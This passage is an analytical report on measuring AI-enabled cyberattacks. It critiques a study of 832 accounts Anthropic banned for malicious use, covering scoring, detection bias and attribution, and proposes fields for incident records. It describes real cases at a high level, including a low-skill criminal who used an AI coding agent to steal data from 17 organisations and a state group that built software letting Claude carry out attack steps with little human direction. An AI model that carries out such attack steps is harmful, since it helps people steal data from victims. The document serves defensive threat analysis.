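The expected number of attacks rises to about 1,430. Anything else in the network that depends on phishing, such as the number of stolen passwords, would change too.

The update is only as accurate as the judgement that the result was three times as likely. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell their products. If a company would have published an alarming report whether or not phishing had become more successful, the report shouldn't change the estimate. Two reports based on the same data should count as one piece of evidence.

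They also suggest combining opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small study. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of people would fall for a certain email, and analysts give that opinion the weight of 10 observations. If 9 of 90 people in a trial then fall for it, the combined estimate is 12 out of 100, or 12%. Jackson and colleagues would set the weight according to the expert's confidence. Murray and colleagues' nine experts were unevenly confident, which is a reason to be cautious about weighting estimates this way.

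Networks like this need regular maintenance, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too little data on AI-enabled attacks to fill in a complicated one. They suggest testing a network by giving it the information available before a real attack and checking whether it predicts what happened.

In one of their examples, from 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In Murray and colleagues' baseline, a ten-person gang succeeds about 13 times a year. The comparison is loose, because the criminal stole data without having to encrypt it, and the case became known partly because it was so unusual. Still, the case fits poorly with the language model's estimate that late-2025 AI would raise a gang's attempts from 200 a year to only 215. To find out how typical such a case is, analysts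 would need records of many ordinary attackers who use AI.

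## What 832 banned accounts show about attackers who use AI

AI companies hold some of the records that analysts need, because people who use a model for an attack leave their requests on the company's servers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. The data come from real attackers rather than experts' guesses, but they can't show how many attackers there are or whether attacks have become more likely.

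### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues picked the 832 from a larger set that Anthropic had banned for this kind of activity, choosing ones with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that Murray and colleagues also used. This selection probably leaves out many people whom Anthropic stopped at their first suspicious request.

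Each account received a score out of 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the user's intent is, how skilled they are and how they avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the request, and whether the user has tools that let it act by itself |
| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential harm |

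The parts of the score resemble the Department of Homeland Security's threat, vulnerability and consequence, but Guru and colleagues add the parts instead of multiplying them. They want to notice someone who has built working malicious software but hasn't yet used it, and multiplying by an impact of zero would give that person a score of zero. As a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, which they accept.

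Adding points is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but the total, like a single rating from a risk matrix, doesn't show whether likelihood or impact is high.

### Why more accounts were rated as risky

Most users wanted help preparing an attack. About 67% used Claude to write malicious software, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. During the year, use shifted towards later stages of an attack. Using Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, while using it for phishing became 8.6% less common. Guru and colleagues report that the growth in higher-risk accounts was concentrated among people who wanted help with the most harmful activities, many of which come late in an attack.

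The shift seems too small to explain the whole rise from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues call it subtle, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, the 54 accounts that moved deeper into networks would make up only 13% of the second half's accounts, even if all 54 came from that half.

A small rise in scores can move many accounts across a cut-off if they were already close to it. If the scores followed a bell curve, with about two-thirds of accounts within 10 points of the average, a 6-point rise in the average would be enough to raise the share of accounts above the cut-off from 33% to 56%.

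The scoring method could produce a rise like this. Vulnerability points depend partly on how much the model could help, so a person who made the same requests all year could score higher once Anthropic released a better model. That would be a real increase in capability, but it wouldn't mean that more people were attacking. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is the rise in the higher-risk share, which could happen even if the number fell.

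### Techniques and skill

The banned accounts suggest that an operation's sophistication is becoming an unreliable sign of who is behind it. Investigators have used it for decades to distinguish states from amateurs and petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. But among the banned accounts, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

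Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten criminal groups for every state group, and that 80% of state groups but only 5% of criminal groups can use a certain technique. If every group that can use the technique does so equally often, an investigator who sees it can be 62% confident that a state is responsible. If AI then lets 60% of criminal groups use it, that figure falls to 12%. An investigator who didn't know about the change would blame states for far too many attacks. They would also underestimate how many other groups can attack, including some that worry less about retaliation.

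However, the gap between 16 and 20 techniques is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools, so an expert who typed brief instructions might have looked like a novice. The counts also cover only techniques that people used Claude for, and experts may not need help with the rest. There is also no matching figure from before AI, so the gap may always have been small. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a well-resourced group, but they did not measure this.

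The highest-scoring case supports their argument better. A Chinese state-sponsored group received the maximum score of 100 after using 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out many steps in a row with little human direction. This may not remain a useful sign of a skilled group, because by September 2026 anyone could download software that does much the same thing, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

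### What a count of banned accounts leaves out

To calculate the likelihood of an attack from detected cases, an analyst has to know what share of attackers the company detects. In this invented example, 10,000 people each use a company's model for one attack a year. In the second year, the company gets better at detecting the more dangerous attackers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk attackers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
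| Lower-risk attackers | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of higher-risk attackers detected | 5% | 30% |
| Share of lower-risk attackers detected | 5% | 5% |
| **Detected cases** | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Higher-risk share of detected cases** | 20% | 60% |

Detected cases double and the higher-risk share triples, although the number and type of attacks are the same in both years. Detected cases could also stay the same while attacks doubled, if attackers learned to hide twice as well.

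Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in their study. Anthropic has since used the findings to improve its detection of the highest-risk users, so a repeat of the study could find a larger share of them for that reason alone.

The number of cases also depends on how investigators work. According to *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, used an earlier version of Anthropic's data with 793 attackers from the first 11 months. That is an average of 72 a month, but the twelfth month, March 2026, added only 39. If Anthropic selected cases the same way throughout, the drop may only mean that investigators hadn't finished with the newest ones. It isn't good evidence that attacks nearly halved that month.

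The 832 accounts don't include attackers who used only other companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google is highly confident that AI helped them find and exploit it, but doesn't believe they used its own Gemini model, so a study of Gemini accounts would have missed them. Adding up every company's cases wouldn't give a reliable total. Some attackers use several models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found, and would be counted more than once. Others run a downloaded model on their own computers and might not be counted at all.

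The number of banned accounts can also differ from the number of attackers. Google found attackers who automatically create and rotate accounts, so one person could have many accounts banned. But one activist hacker spent a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

Finally, an account can be banned whether or not its attack succeeded. The Chinese group with the maximum score targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. OpenAI says in its 2025 report that it can't independently verify what attackers do outside its platform. A ban might prevent an attack, or the attacker might continue with another model.

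### New attackers, busier attackers and new targets

The survey on computer worms asked people how willing they thought attackers would be, whereas threat reports from AI companies describe what attackers did. According to Anthropic's September report, people chose the targets and decided how to make money from them even in highly automated operations. Willingness therefore still depends on people, but AI could affect it by drawing in new attackers, making existing ones more active, or changing what they go after. The evidence comes mostly from striking examples, and Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse", so they can show that a kind of misuse happens but not how often.

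The activist hacker may be an example of a new attacker. In spring 2026, this French-speaking person targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14. They published a searchable collection of stolen data about people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic believes a campaign like this would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. If so, AI gave a motivated person the means to attack, but we can't tell from the campaign whether it also made them more willing to.

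Another of Anthropic's cases involved Chinese-speaking operators who targeted about 50 organisations. Two were undergraduates, but one of them had already interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so that student may have been heading for this work even without AI. The criminal with limited skills who stole data from 17 organisations in 2025 is more likely to be a newcomer brought in by AI.

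Google considers the cost of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). A newcomer may therefore need less skill than before but either more money or stolen access.

Other evidence also suggests that AI helps existing attackers work faster. OpenAI repeatedly found people adding AI to methods they already used, and in 2025 it found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities. Google investigated an attacker, probably motivated by money, who took under six hours to plan and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established data-theft group, who went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems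 in about three hours. In November 2026 Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses with "much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

The experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed about whether gangs would use the time AI saves them to attack more often. To find out, analysts would need to know how often each gang attacked before it used AI.

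The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025, according to NewsTimes' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026). We can't tell from this widely quoted figure whether there were more attacks or existing attackers took up AI. If the total number of attacks had stayed the same while the share by attackers who use AI rose from 20% to 38%, the increase would have been about the same.

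The best-documented change in what attackers seek is that they now try to steal access to AI. A Russian-speaking group that used to break into hotel-booking and financial companies attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, which it never got, and its motive was probably still money. Attackers can sell stolen access or use it to run further attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name.

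Anthropic also argues that AI makes less valuable targets worth attacking by making attacks cheaper. For example, if an attack costs a criminal $3,000 in labour and brings in $1,000 on average, it isn't worth making. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable. This argument is plausible, but it is an economic inference rather than a documented change.

Some people who take part in attacks may be forced to. OpenAI banned a network of accounts, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams. Some of the conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). These conversations don't prove what happened to anyone, but they fit other reports of gangs forcing trafficked people to work as scammers. In such cases, the number of attacks depends on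 what the organisers want, and counting everyone involved would overstate how many people choose to attack.

Although techniques now reveal less about who is attacking, an attacker's choice of victims can still reveal a lot about motive. A suspected Russian state operator in Anthropic's report used AI in similar ways to the ShinyHunters affiliates and the activist hacker. The operator concentrated on Ukrainian officials and drone technology, while the affiliates looked for customer data and demanded payment, and the activist published data about political opponents.

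### What incident reports would have to record

Police, victims and AI companies each see different parts of an attack. To estimate how AI changes likelihood, their reports would need to include details that a description of the techniques leaves out:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Are there more attackers? | The person or group behind each set of accounts, and when they first attacked anyone |
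| Did AI make the attack possible? | Which steps AI helped with, and whether the attacker had managed them before |
| Are existing attackers more active? | All known attempts by the same group, including failures, before and after it began using AI |
| Has AI changed what they want? | Earlier targets, demands, use of stolen data, and any explanation the attacker gave |
| Has detection changed? | How investigators found the case, and whether they could have found it a year earlier |

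The reports would also have to cover attackers who don't use AI. If their attacks became more common at the same rate, the cause might be something other than AI, such as higher ransom payments.

Comparing separate records could also help estimate how many attackers companies miss. Suppose a company has banned 500 attackers. Police then arrest 40 people for other reasons and find from their computers that all of them had used the company's model for attacks. If the company had already banned 10 of the 40, it probably detects about a quarter of such attackers, so there would be about 2,000 in total. The true number would be higher if both the police and the company are more likely to catch careless attackers.
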